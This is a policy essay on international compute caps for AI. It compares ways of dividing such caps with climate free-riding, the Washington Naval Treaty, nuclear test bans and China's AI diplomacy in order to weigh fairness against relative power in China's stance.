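Climate free-riding gives the complying state longer to respond, but that does not make it more forgivable than breaking out of a compute cap. Much of the carbon dioxide from an extra decade of coal will stay in the air for centuries, and a species or coral island lost to warming will not come back if the free-rider later cuts its emissions. A breakout may do less permanent harm, since the complying state could still overtake the cheat, as the leader does in Gan's simulation.

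The two kinds of agreement therefore differ in how cheating affects the power the United States and China have over each other, rather than in whether the harm is irreversible. Extra warming harms the free-rider too, and the complying state can still stop its own emissions cuts or tax the free-rider's exports. Breaking out of a compute cap could leave the complying state unable to respond, and the cheating state would gain from that.

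Free-riding on a climate treaty can still harm some countries more than many breakouts from a compute cap would. Tuvalu, whose highest point is less than five metres above the sea, could lose much of its territory because larger states keep emitting, and it cannot make them stop. The emitters would not gain power over Tuvalu by flooding it, however. Climate thresholds could also leave less time to respond. If a small amount of extra warming set off the collapse of an ice sheet, later emissions cuts might not stop it, but the free-rider's own coast would flood too.

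A breakout can also cause shared, irreversible harm. In Gan's example, it raises the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 20 per cent for both countries, including the one that cheated. As under a climate treaty, the shared danger gives each government a reason to comply if it takes that danger seriously, but each still needs to know in time to respond whether the other is complying.

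## Equal ceilings, freezes and lighter limits for the weaker side

Even with perfect inspections, the two governments would have to agree on how much compute each may keep. The rule they choose could change the balance of power more than the overall size of the cap.

### Four ways to divide a cap

Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 20, although the real ratio is nearer seven to one. The table shows the most each could hold under four rules.

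| Rule | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 100 | 20 | 5 to 1 | 80 |
| Both cut by a fifth | 80 | 16 | 5 to 1 | 64 |
| Leader cuts, follower may grow (CBDR-style) | 80 | 40 | 2 to 1 | 40 |
| Equal ceiling of 60 | 60 | 60 | 1 to 1 | 0 |

A freeze takes no chips from either side and preserves the leader's advantage. The proportional cut removes 20 units from the leader and 4 from the follower, which leaves their ratio unchanged. Under the CBDR-style rule, the leader loses 20 units and the follower can gain 20. The equal ceiling makes the leader scrap 40 units and lets the follower triple its stock, which ends the lead.

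The equal ceiling therefore helps the follower more than the rule designed to favour it does. In climate talks, by contrast, China would have to cut the most if every country had the same ceiling in tonnes, because it emits the most.

Room to grow helps a country only if it can get the chips. If export controls and weak factories held the follower to 30 units, the leader would still have twice as much under the equal ceiling, though it would have scrapped 40 units to comply.

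Both sides would also gain whatever safety the cap brought. Under Grieco's formula, a leader with a k of 0.5 would accept the CBDR-style rule if it valued that safety at more than 40 units of compute, and the equal ceiling if it valued the safety at more than 80.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets an equal ceiling on training runs. Developers in both countries have already exceeded it, so the follower would have no room to grow. The leader would still give up more, because it has more chips it could otherwise combine in a very large run.

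The leader can lose some chips with the least harm, and every chip it scraps narrows its lead. A demand that the leader cut first could therefore come from a concern for fairness or for power.

A more specific principle of fairness, such as equal shares per person, may not reveal it either. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so dividing the 120 units by population would give China 96 and the United States 24.

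A better test is whether the follower would leave a third country with 2 units room to catch up too.

### What happens as the stocks grow

The comparison so far has used today's compute stocks, but both sides' stocks would keep growing without a deal. If the leader triples its stock every year and the follower doubles its own, stocks of 100 and 20 become 900 and 80 after two years. The leader would then have more than 11 times the follower's stock, up from 5 times, so a freeze today would protect the follower from falling further behind.

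If the follower instead quadruples its stock every year, the result is 900 to 320, or about 2.8 to 1, and a freeze would harm it. At those rates, the follower would overtake the leader in about five and a half years. In general, the uncapped leader-to-follower ratio after t years is 5 × (L/F)^t, where L and F are the two sides' yearly growth factors. A freeze improves the follower's relative position whenever L is larger than F.

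This assumes that only the ratio matters. In the second case the gap still grows from 80 to 580 units over the two years, so a follower that worried about the gap and looked only two years ahead might want the freeze anyway.

Relative-power reasoning therefore does not always predict that the follower will resist a limit. In the first case, the freeze would make the follower forgo 60 units of growth and the leader 800. A follower government defending its right to develop should object, but one worried about its rival should sign because the leader would give up more.

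It is unclear which case describes China. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* that Huawei's best chip is about five times worse than Nvidia's and, on Huawei's roadmap, will be 17 times worse in two years. That would widen the gap in quality by a factor of about 1.8 a year, compared with 1.5 in the first example. McGuire helped run the export controls, so he has some reason to think that they work, but his forecast relies on Huawei's own plans.

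The gap between the two countries' models is not clearly widening. McGuire's host, Sebastian Mallaby, puts it at three to six months, and McGuire accepts that Chinese developers keep up partly by training on the answers of American models. A freeze on chips might therefore suit China, which would gain less from a freeze on what models can do. Chinese planners may also expect their own chip industry to do better than its roadmap, in which case they would see a freeze as a way of holding China back.

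### Japan and the naval ratios

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a lower limit on capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) than the United States and Britain. Article IV allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each (FCDO, 1924). The limits for the three largest navies are known as the 5:5:3 ratio.

Japan had wanted seven tons for every ten American tons. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, explains why Japan gave way. Officials in Tokyo told the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, that if the talks collapsed, there would be a building race in which Japan could not match American numbers. Katō told colleagues that "it will be to our advantage to keep them tied down" to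 the ratio.

This closely matches the first trend case. Japan accepted inferiority because it expected to fall further behind without a treaty. It also could not afford the fleet it had planned. Nakatani adds that Katō wanted good relations with the United States and won a ban on further fortifying islands in the Pacific as compensation for the lower ratio. That ban also concerned relative power, because the American fleet would have been less of a threat near Japan without stronger bases there.

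Hull acknowledged Japan's notice of withdrawal on 29 December 1934 (*Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, 1934). The notice, reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), ended the treaty after 31 December 1936.

Japan appealed to both fairness and security. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito asked to replace the ratio system with a new agreement that would be "just, fair and adequate". The Foreign Office in Tokyo argued in a *Japanese Statement* that advances in warships and aircraft had left Japan insecure under unequal treaties. It wanted the same upper limit for every power, set as low as possible.

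Norman Davis, who led the American delegation at the naval conference that followed in London, told the Senate that an equal ceiling would turn the 5-5-3 ratio into either 3-3-3 or 5-5-5 (*Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, 1936). The United States and Britain would each have had to scrap 210,000 tons of capital ships, or Japan could have built 210,000 tons more.

The Americans replied that equal navies would not make the countries equally secure. In *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, Davis argued that some countries were easier to defend because of their geography and would have a clear advantage if their navies were as large as the others'. He proposed instead that every country cut its navy by the same proportion. A cut of a fifth, for example, would have left the United States with 420,000 tons and Japan with 252,000, still a ratio of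 5 to 3. Each government appealed to the version of equality that favoured its own navy.

The trend had changed by then. According to Costlow, American shipbuilding did not keep pace with Japan's between 1921 and 1938, and the slow American and British response tempted Japanese leaders to think they could build a rival fleet. Japan was closer to the second trend case, where the limit holds the follower back.

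Power is only part of the explanation. Many Japanese officers found the ratio humiliating from the start. Costlow recounts that on the day Japan accepted it, the naval officer Katō Kanji shouted in tears that war with America had begun. Yet most historians, he says, think Japan gained more from the conference than anyone else. A limit can therefore serve the follower's interests and still lose support at home because it is unequal.

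### China and the test ban

On 25 July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had already carried out more than 500 tests between them, and could continue underground. China had not yet tested a weapon. The treaty did not forbid China to start testing underground, but that would have been harder for a beginner.

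China refused to join and six days later made a much larger counter-proposal, which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes in *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. China asked every country to renounce nuclear weapons and destroy its stocks. As first steps, states would close their foreign military bases, create nuclear-free zones and end all tests, including underground ones.

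China exploded its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. In a statement that day, the Chinese Government (1964) called the test ban "a big fraud" that protected the three powers' nuclear monopoly and restrained other countries. It said the American nuclear threat had forced China to develop nuclear weapons.

Total prohibition is an equal ceiling of zero. It would have required the existing nuclear powers to give up their whole arsenals, and China to give up only its plans. China also risked little by proposing it, because it could be confident that the others would refuse. China complained that the treaty was unequal, but it was objecting to unequal military power and said little about poverty or development. The episode fits the relative-power explanation better, though a country facing nuclear threats might have wanted a bomb even if it didn't care how it ranked.

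China's later conduct suggests that it was willing to accept a limit without equality. In September 1996, two months after its last nuclear test, it signed the treaty banning all such tests. It had carried out about 45, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. (Neither country has ratified the treaty.) China apparently accepted a permanent disadvantage in test experience once it had tested enough for its own purposes.

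### China's refusal of three-way nuclear limits

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. The United States wants a replacement that includes China. China refused in August 2025, when a spokesman called the idea "neither reasonable nor realistic", according to TRT World's *Beijing rejects Trump's call to include China in denuclearisation talks with Russia*. Infobae's *China ve "injusto e irracional" exigir a Pekín participar en las conversaciones* (2026) reports that China refused again after Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked in February.

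Trump raised the matter again in October. The Irish Times' *Of nuclear arms and men* (2026) notes that China has long argued that its arsenal is too far behind those of the United States and Russia for it to take part. UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair* cites estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that in January 2026 China had 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420. China's arsenal is about an eighth the size of the American one.

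An equal ceiling, unlike a proportional cut, would not lock in that inequality. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and if a new treaty gave China the same number, China could more than double its entire stockpile before the limit constrained it. If China wanted only a fair number, it should at least be interested in discussing such a ceiling. Its refusal suggests that it has other concerns, such as what inspectors would see and what the treaty would leave out. For example, it objects strongly to American missile defence, which could make a small arsenal less useful however many warheads the treaty allowed.

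China may also expect its position to improve. Clarke (2025), of the Australia-China Relations Institute, suggests that China may consider arms control with the United States only once it reaches at least parity. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* cites the Pentagon's view that China has "no appetite" for talks. If Clarke is right, this is the second trend case, where a follower that is catching up refuses to stop.

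Parity in total warheads is a long way off, however. Trump said in 2025 that China would catch up within five years. To go from 620 warheads to 5,042 in that time, its arsenal would have to grow by about 52 per cent a year. SIPRI's estimate rose by about 3 per cent between 2025 and 2026, though estimates of a secret arsenal are rough and the figure has risen faster in other years. China's acceptance of the 1996 test ban is also evidence against the idea that it always waits for parity.

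In December 2026 the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that the three countries would hold talks after all. Talks on reducing risk need not limit warheads, so China can take part without giving up its position on warhead numbers. Similarly, a country could join an AI incident hotline without accepting a compute cap.

### "Special and primary" responsibility

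China set out the principle behind its refusals in a white paper that its State Council Information Office published in November 2025. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) says that the countries with the largest arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities" for disarmament and should make deep, verifiable and legally binding cuts. It also says that all nuclear-weapon states should join multilateral negotiations "when conditions are ripe".

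This resembles CBDR. Every nuclear state shares the final duty to give up its weapons, but some must act earlier and do more. The idea is older than CBDR. In 1978, 14 years before the climate convention, a United Nations special session on disarmament assigned a special responsibility to the states with the most important nuclear arsenals.

China's nuclear principle is similar in form to CBDR, but the two also differ in how they assign duties. CBDR goes by wealth and past emissions, while China's principle goes by the size of a country's arsenal. Britain is a rich country with about 225 warheads, so a test based on wealth would give it a heavy duty, but under China's principle it can wait to disarm, as China can. Unlike CBDR, the white paper does not call on the larger powers to pay anyone. It calls for "undiminished security for all", meaning that no state should be less safe at any stage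 of disarmament.

China also no longer attaches a number to the principle. In 1982 its foreign minister told another UN session that China would join in once the two superpowers had stopped testing and making nuclear weapons and had halved their arsenals. Both have since cut by more than three-quarters, although they continue to modernise what they have left. If fairness were China's only concern, it could say how small the other arsenals would have to be.

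Outside analysts have noticed the same gap. Security Outlines' *Moralising Arms Control Vocabulary* points out that the white paper invokes fairness without mentioning parity or numerical limits. Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* says that China has used the formula to avoid serious arms control talks. That fairly describes the formula's effect, but China's argument has some substance. The United States has eight times as many warheads as China, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* says that China has been consistent over time in refusing to reduce its own arsenal.

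Elsewhere in the white paper, China does make a developmental argument, about access to technology. It opposes export controls that restrict developing countries' peaceful use of science, and it defends their right to nuclear energy. China thus uses one argument about limits on weapons and another about limits on technology that also has civilian uses, and both would apply to a compute cap.

### American objections to AI arms control

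American critics of AI arms control usually consider relative gains from the leader's point of view. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China would cheat, because the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore a treaty that American courts would enforce in the United States. Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China is behind in chips and advanced models, so it would gain if others slowed down. They think nobody could verify a limit, because the same model can do legal work and plan a phishing attack. They want the United States to act alone and deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud services and talent.

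They disclose in a footnote that the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the middle of the article, which contains the case against verification, and that the ideas there came from a conversation with it. That doesn't make the case wrong, but it should be given less weight than independent research. The case also fits badly with their own policy. They say that inspections and ceilings cannot work on computing power, yet their alternative depends on keeping track of advanced chips, including those already in circulation, and they admit that some chips get past the present controls.

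Their argument about slowing down is stronger. If the United States is pulling ahead, a freeze protects China, as in the first trend example. But Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the American hold on the supply chain will last only five to ten years. If the lead starts to shrink after that, a freeze would favour the United States, and China would have less reason to agree to one. Their argument is therefore against signing now, but it also gives the United States a reason to negotiate before its advantage fades.

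Their main examples of cheating are Germany between the wars and the Soviet Union. China's record under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans those weapons for everyone, is more encouraging. According to the white paper, China had received 701 international inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. These figures are China's own, and a chemical plant is less sensitive than a leading AI laboratory, but they show that China will admit inspectors under some treaties.

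The R Street Institute accepts dialogue and crisis channels with China but opposes any binding limit, which it says would let other countries catch up. It also argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because a model's number of parameters (the values it learns in training) is a poor guide to its abilities. That is true of parameters, but a compute cap would be measured in chips, which are a closer equivalent of battleships.

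Tonnage was an imperfect measure as well. The 1922 treaty did not limit the number of smaller warships, so Japan and Britain put more effort into cruisers, and Japan soon led the world in heavy ones. A cap on chips could similarly push developers towards better algorithms. This possibility supports R Street's warning more than the lack of a unit does.

McGuire says the Biden administration considered managing AI jointly with China but rejected the idea. Officials thought joint management would be much riskier than a large American lead, which they believed they could achieve. They also doubted China would cooperate in good faith. According to McGuire, the Chinese see arms control as a tool the United States used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War. Mallaby, who had just visited China, found people there more open to AI governance than McGuire's account implies. McGuire does hope for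 narrow cooperation on safety, like the quiet American and Soviet work on locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

The critics disagree about whether China wants AI arms control. Dodge and Hochberg say China strongly prefers it, because limits would help it catch up. McGuire says China distrusts it, because limits keep weaker countries down. Both sides explain China's attitude by relative power, so that explanation predicts little unless we know the terms of the cap and whether the gap between the two countries is widening or narrowing. China might welcome an equal ceiling that made the United States scrap chips, but refuse a freeze that foreign inspectors enforced in Chinese data centres.

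## Developmental equity in China's AI diplomacy

Chinese diplomats talk about AI mainly in terms of development, whereas China's objections to nuclear limits are mostly about the size of other countries' arsenals. Since 2023, the diplomats have presented AI as a way for poorer countries to grow faster and warned that a few rich countries may keep it to themselves. This is the best evidence that fairness shapes China's stance, and anyone who thinks security and relative power explain the stance better has to account for it.

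### From the 2023 Initiative to Xi's Shanghai speech

President Xi announced China's basic position on 18 October 2023. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* calls AI governance "a common task faced by all countries in the world". In the full Chinese text, China claims that every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. It asks for aid to help developing countries catch up in AI and in their capacity to govern it, and wants them to have a bigger say in global rules. It also opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to create barriers to development or cut AI supply chains.

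China named no country, but the United States had imposed broad controls on chip exports to China a year earlier and tightened them the day before Xi's announcement. The timing was probably a coincidence, since Chinese officials must have prepared the text well in advance, but the complaint about supply chains plainly fits American policy. China still uses the text, which it submitted in November 2025 as its contribution to a UN panel on science and technology for development (China, 2025).

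In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building, meaning the training, infrastructure and institutions a country needs to use AI. China's delegation to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (2024) said that 143 states had co-sponsored the resolution, and linked it to developing countries' wish to develop AI on equal terms, use it peacefully and share in its results. China's UN mission, quoted in *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026), said the resolution also favours an open, fair and non-discriminatory business environment. This wording is much milder than the Initiative's language about barriers, and the United States supported the resolution.

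China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said more bluntly at a UN meeting on capacity-building that September that AI "should not and cannot become a tool for maintaining hegemony". The quotation is from Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło's translation of the speech, published in English as *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*.

China's 2025 plan dealt more directly with compute. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, as published by Digital Watch, called for faster construction of computing capacity and data centres around the world. It also promised to support countries in the Global South in building AI "based on their own national conditions". Premier Li Qiang, who presented the plan in Shanghai, warned that a few countries and companies might monopolise AI, and listed the short supply of chips as an obstacle. A cap on the total stock of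 chips would work against this programme unless it left poorer countries room to build.

At the same conference, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. Later that year, China's delegation to the chemical weapons body repeated that a few countries must not monopolise the development and governance of AI. Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, report that 29 countries, including Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement to establish the proposed organisation just before the next conference in July 2026.

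Xi made the strongest fairness claim so far when he opened that conference on 17 July. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked governments to help the Global South close the AI divide and "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI". This resembles the climate argument about past emissions, but Xi did not ask the countries that developed AI first to pay the others or limit their own AI development. On barriers, he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and said no country should place its own security above that of others.

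Xi also promised that over five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places, set up AI centres with six regional groupings and provide a weather-warning system to 30 countries. If about 130 developing countries shared the training places equally, each would get seven or eight a year. Xi did not pledge chips or computing time, which most of these countries lack.

### Whether China applies CBDR to AI

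China has not made these claims in the language of CBDR in its main statements on AI, though it uses that language in climate talks. The Chinese phrase, 共同但有区别的责任, does not occur in the 2023 Initiative or in Xinhua's Chinese text of Xi's speech. The English phrase does not occur in the official translation of that speech or in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (Sun, 2026), a speech by the foreign ministry's AI coordinator, Sun Xiaobo. Chinese-language searches for the phrase together with AI found no official text that applies it to AI. The searches could have missed a passage in a longer document or a remark in a minor speech, but the principle does not appear to be a prominent part of China's public position on AI.

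The Initiative also differs from CBDR in substance. China asks for equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules for all countries, whereas CBDR justifies unequal rules, such as Kyoto's targets for developed countries alone. In AI, China is arguing about access, and because it cannot buy the best chips, it has good reason to ask for the same rules as everyone else.

In one sentence of the Initiative, China does place a greater duty on some states, saying that all countries, and major powers especially, should be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI. China calls itself a major country, so it accepts this duty too. But the duty is vague and, like the "special and primary" responsibility in China's nuclear white paper, depends on power rather than wealth.

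CBDR is absent from China's AI diplomacy, perhaps only because governments have not yet begun to negotiate a binding AI obligation that they would need to divide among themselves. China might well raise the principle if they did.

Chinese scholars come closer to the idea of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR). Ding Yihao, a professor of Marxism at Northeastern University in Shenyang, argued in *Guangming Daily* in October 2026 that uniform rules cannot suit countries at different stages of development. He would set common ethical minimums and let each country adapt the details, but he says national differences do not excuse breaking the minimums. Although the Communist Party runs the newspaper, this is a scholar's proposal rather than government policy. Ding does not use the term CBDR, and his subject is AI ethics, so he does not say how much compute anyone should have.

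An article in the Chinese journal *Economic and Social Development*, which HK01 reprinted in 2026, objects to putting rich and poor countries under the same rules when their technology is so unequal. It gives the European Union's AI Act as an example, because companies in poorer countries may lack the staff and money to comply. This objection appears to conflict with the official demand for equal rules. A diplomat could reconcile the two by asking for equal access to technology and lighter regulation for latecomers, but China does not explicitly take this position in its main texts.

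### What two document studies found

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, of the University of Łódź in Poland, measured how often China's diplomats connect AI with development. They collected 794 Chinese-language documents from 2024 and 2025 from the website of China's UN mission and marked passages on AI and six other themes. They counted how often a passage about AI also dealt with each of the other themes. Development came first, with 165 of the 412 pairings (40 per cent), and a category for hegemony and the West came last, with 7.

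Chinese diplomats talk about development on almost every subject, so the 40 per cent should be compared with a baseline. The right-hand column below, calculated from the study's totals, shows how common each theme is among all the coded passages that are not about AI.

| Theme | Share of pairings with AI | Share of non-AI passages |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 40.0% | 34.0% |
| Governance | 29.4% | 7.9% |
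| Security | 13.1% | 23.7% |
| Society | 8.7% | 23.9% |
| Economy | 7.0% | 7.6% |
| Hegemony and the West | 1.7% | 2.9% |

When the subject is AI, development is only slightly more prominent, governance is nearly four times as prominent, and security is a little over half as prominent. The comparison is rough because the two columns count different things, and the study's text and table give different sizes for the hegemony category (196 passages or 232). Still, it suggests that China's AI diplomacy at the UN is distinctive for its focus on who makes the rules.

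The count also doesn't separate fairness from rivalry well. One speech in the study opposes "small circles" of countries and the cutting of supply chains, arguing that such barriers violate the rights of all countries, "especially developing countries". A researcher could reasonably code that passage as development, although it is also a complaint about American policy. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so passages coded as security may concern accidents as well as military threats.

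Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło conclude that China is deliberately ambiguous. Its diplomats appeal to fairness and inclusiveness without defining them, and say little about enforcement or about surveillance at home. This lets many governments agree with China while committing it to very little. China's speeches are vague, but so are UN speeches on most subjects, and the study does not compare them with any other country's.

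Documents written for domestic readers give a different picture. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, technical standards, company papers and two Chinese scholarly drafts of an AI law. They gathered the documents in April 2024 and left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. Bilingual researchers extracted 430 passages, sorted them by risk and type of regulation, and rated the agreement between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak.

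They found strong agreement on the need for AI to be reliable and for users to know how it works. Agreement was moderate on dangerous capabilities, testing and licensing, and weak on privacy, liability and "input controls", which are restrictions on data or computing resources. A compute cap would be an input control, one of the areas where the two countries' documents had little in common.

That result is weak evidence of whether fairness matters to China. None of the study's main categories covers the sharing of AI between rich and poor countries, so it could not have detected a domestic concern with development. Siddiqui and colleagues also based the ratings on their own judgment and did not formally test whether other readers would agree, and much of the American material came from a Biden executive order that President Trump has since rescinded. They did find Chinese draft laws that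 would use a model's capability or training compute to decide who must register or seek a licence. Some Chinese legal experts evidently accept compute as a basis for regulation at home, but this does not amount to support for an international cap.

### Whose equity

The gap China describes is real. Countries other than the United States and China have only about 18 per cent of the world's AI compute between them. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University explains in *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide* (Yang, 2026) that because developing countries lack the computers to process their valuable local data, the data goes abroad and most of the profit stays there.

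China has much less compute per person than the United States but more than most developing countries. On the earlier working figures, the United States has the equivalent of about 41 H100s for every thousand people, China about 1.4, and the rest of the world about 0.6. The last figure includes Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, so most developing countries must have far less. China's complaint about American dominance can therefore be sincere, even though a country like Kenya could say much the same about China.

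Chinese officials usually group China with developing countries. In July, Xi spoke of helping "Global South countries", and a month later Sun described this as helping "other Global South countries", which implies that China is one of them. The article reprinted by HK01 goes further and describes American technology restrictions as limits on a Global South that China represents.

When China describes its achievements, it often compares itself with the world's AI leaders instead. The state newspaper Global Times says in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* that six of the world's ten largest applicants for generative AI patents have their headquarters in China. A consultation draft on AI governance by Tsinghua University and Alibaba puts the United States in front, with China and Europe behind it, so it does not present China as a poor country. *A Divided South*, a July 2026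 report by the Fudan scholars Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang, discusses how access to compute and chips divides developing countries from one another.

If governments applied CBDR consistently to AI, China would have duties as well as claims. Suppose the United States and China set up a fund of $10 billion a year to buy computing time for poorer countries. China would pay about $1.2 billion a year if they split the cost by how much compute each has, and nearly $4 billion if they split it by the size of their economies. The United States would owe more under either rule, as it does for past emissions.

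The same reasoning applies to a cap. The United States would cut first because it has the most compute, but China would have to accept limits long before Kenya did. So CBDR is an awkward principle for China to introduce, while a demand for equal rights places no burden on it. China has still offered help with AI, but it sets the terms, as it does with its climate finance.

### Why China makes the claim

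Evidence beyond speeches supports the view that China is sincere about developmental equity. China argued for developing countries' access to technology before the United States imposed broad chip controls in October 2022. In December 2021, for example, it won a UN General Assembly resolution on the peaceful uses of technology. However, the United States had been restricting Huawei since 2019, so China already had a grievance. China's income per person is about a sixth of America's, and its leaders can remember when foreign governments decided what technology it could buy.

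Chinese developers also give away some of their best models. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 for anyone to download, and Ng and Chan report that Chinese open models appeal to developing countries partly because they are often cheaper than American ones. But a user would need more than half a million dollars' worth of chips just to hold Kimi K3 in memory. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes at half a byte each, which requires 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility, so a university in a poor country that ran the model on its own machines would have to accept inspection.

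Open models also help Chinese companies by attracting users and outside developers. Releasing them for free is therefore weak evidence of generosity, but poorer countries benefit whatever the motive.

Coalition-building explains the form of China's claims rather well. Each UN member has one vote and most members are developing countries, so China gains by presenting AI governance as a development issue and insisting that it be discussed at the UN. Global Times' *Make AI governance a new 'intersection' for global cooperation* describes how more than 50 countries and international organisations attended a meeting of a UN group that China leads with Zambia. Broad principles help build such a coalition because a government can support them without choosing between Washington and Beijing.

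Fewer countries have supported China when doing so required more commitment. Its resolution had 143 co-sponsors, while its new organisation had 29 signatories. The comparison is a little unfair, because joining a treaty takes longer and more countries may still sign. The United States is also recruiting. George Chen, a consultant quoted by Ng and Chan, sees the organisation as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains whose members include India and the Philippines. Both are large developing countries, and evidently neither thought China's argument about barriers obliged it to stay out.

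China's opposition to export controls explains much of what it says about AI and development. It repeatedly objects to technological barriers or monopolies, even when discussing aid to poorer countries. Training places for engineers in Zambia have little to do with whether Nvidia may sell its best chips in Shanghai, yet China presents both as questions of equal development. China has also restricted its own exports, including rare earths in 2025, which makes its objection to cutting supply chains look selective.

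American policy has at times strengthened China's argument. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have limited most countries, including many developing ones, to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each over about two years unless they obtained special terms. The Trump administration withdrew it in May before it took effect. The rule would have been a compute cap imposed by one country on most others, and poorer countries had good reason to find it unfair. China's complaint about barriers also applied to other countries, though China faced the tightest restrictions.

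These motives can coexist, because a government can believe in a principle and still use it to win votes and attack a rival's policy. But coalition-building and opposition to export controls explain more of the details, including why China prefers equal rights to CBDR, why it complains about chips in speeches on aid, and why it promises training but leaves out any duty that would grow with its strength. A sincere concern for fairness would be easier to see if China paid for other countries' compute on a large scale, or supported a cap that bound it more tightly than it bound poorer countries.

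That gives some support to the view that relative power matters more, but less than it may seem. Export controls slow China's economy as well as its armed forces, so a government that cared only about growth would object to them too. Equal rules would also suit China both economically and militarily, because an equal ceiling on chips would leave it room to build, whereas Kenya would gain the same right but could not afford to use it.

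## Security and relative power in China's response to AI limits

Most of the countries that hear China's speeches on AI and development would have little part in a compute cap. China's dealings with the United States are a better test of its motives than these speeches, because the two governments would have to agree on the cap's terms.

If developmental equity explains China's stance, aid and access to technology could persuade it to accept a lasting gap in compute, and it would also accept duties towards weaker states. If relative power explains the stance, China would refuse a lasting gap whatever aid came with it, but would be interested in parity or a freeze that stopped the American lead from widening.

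"Whatever aid came with it" is too strong if taken literally. Suppose a cap kept China 12 million H100s behind the United States, the present gap on the earlier working figures, and Chinese officials would pay $10 billion a year to close each million of that gap. Aid worth more than $120 billion a year would then win them over. If they would pay only $100 million a year for each million chips, $1.2 billion a year would be enough. The two framings differ on how much aid China would need, and a government that worries about its rival may ask for more than any American government would pay.

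Economic growth is a third possible motive, and it overlaps with the other two. The table shows how a government with each motive would probably respond to four offers.

| Offer to China | Mainly concerned with fairness | Mainly concerned with relative power | Mainly concerned with its own growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A freeze on chip stocks, with generous aid | Accepts if poorer countries may still build | Refuses, unless it expects to fall further behind | Accepts if the aid is worth more than the lost growth |
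| An equal ceiling on chips, with no help for poorer countries | Objects on their behalf | Accepts if it can obtain the chips | Accepts if the ceiling is high |
| An equal ceiling on the largest training runs | Accepts, since few poor countries train at that scale | Decides by who would otherwise pull ahead in models | Accepts if existing uses can continue |
| A duty to pay for poorer countries' compute | Accepts | Accepts only if it gains influence | Refuses |

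The United States has made none of these offers, so the record of the two governments' talks is only indirect evidence.

### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to open talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, and officials from both countries met in Geneva the following May. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) goes further, saying that the Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its controls on advanced chips.

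In the first version, China was airing a grievance; in the second, it was using the talks to bargain for chips. Most accounts of the closed sessions seem to come from Americans, who have an interest in blaming the other side. China's brief summary, published at the time, confirms that its delegates objected to American restrictions. According to the American summary, the United States complained about China's misuse of AI, so both delegations arrived with grievances.

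Even the stronger version would not prove that China sees AI safety as a contest for power. The Economist notes that China also broke off climate talks with the United States in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. China has evidently been willing to use talks on a common danger as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Sullivan helped design the chip controls, so he has some reason to blame Chinese suspicion rather than the controls for the failure. His reading also concerns trust more than power, since a government that expects a trap might refuse even a limit that would strengthen it.

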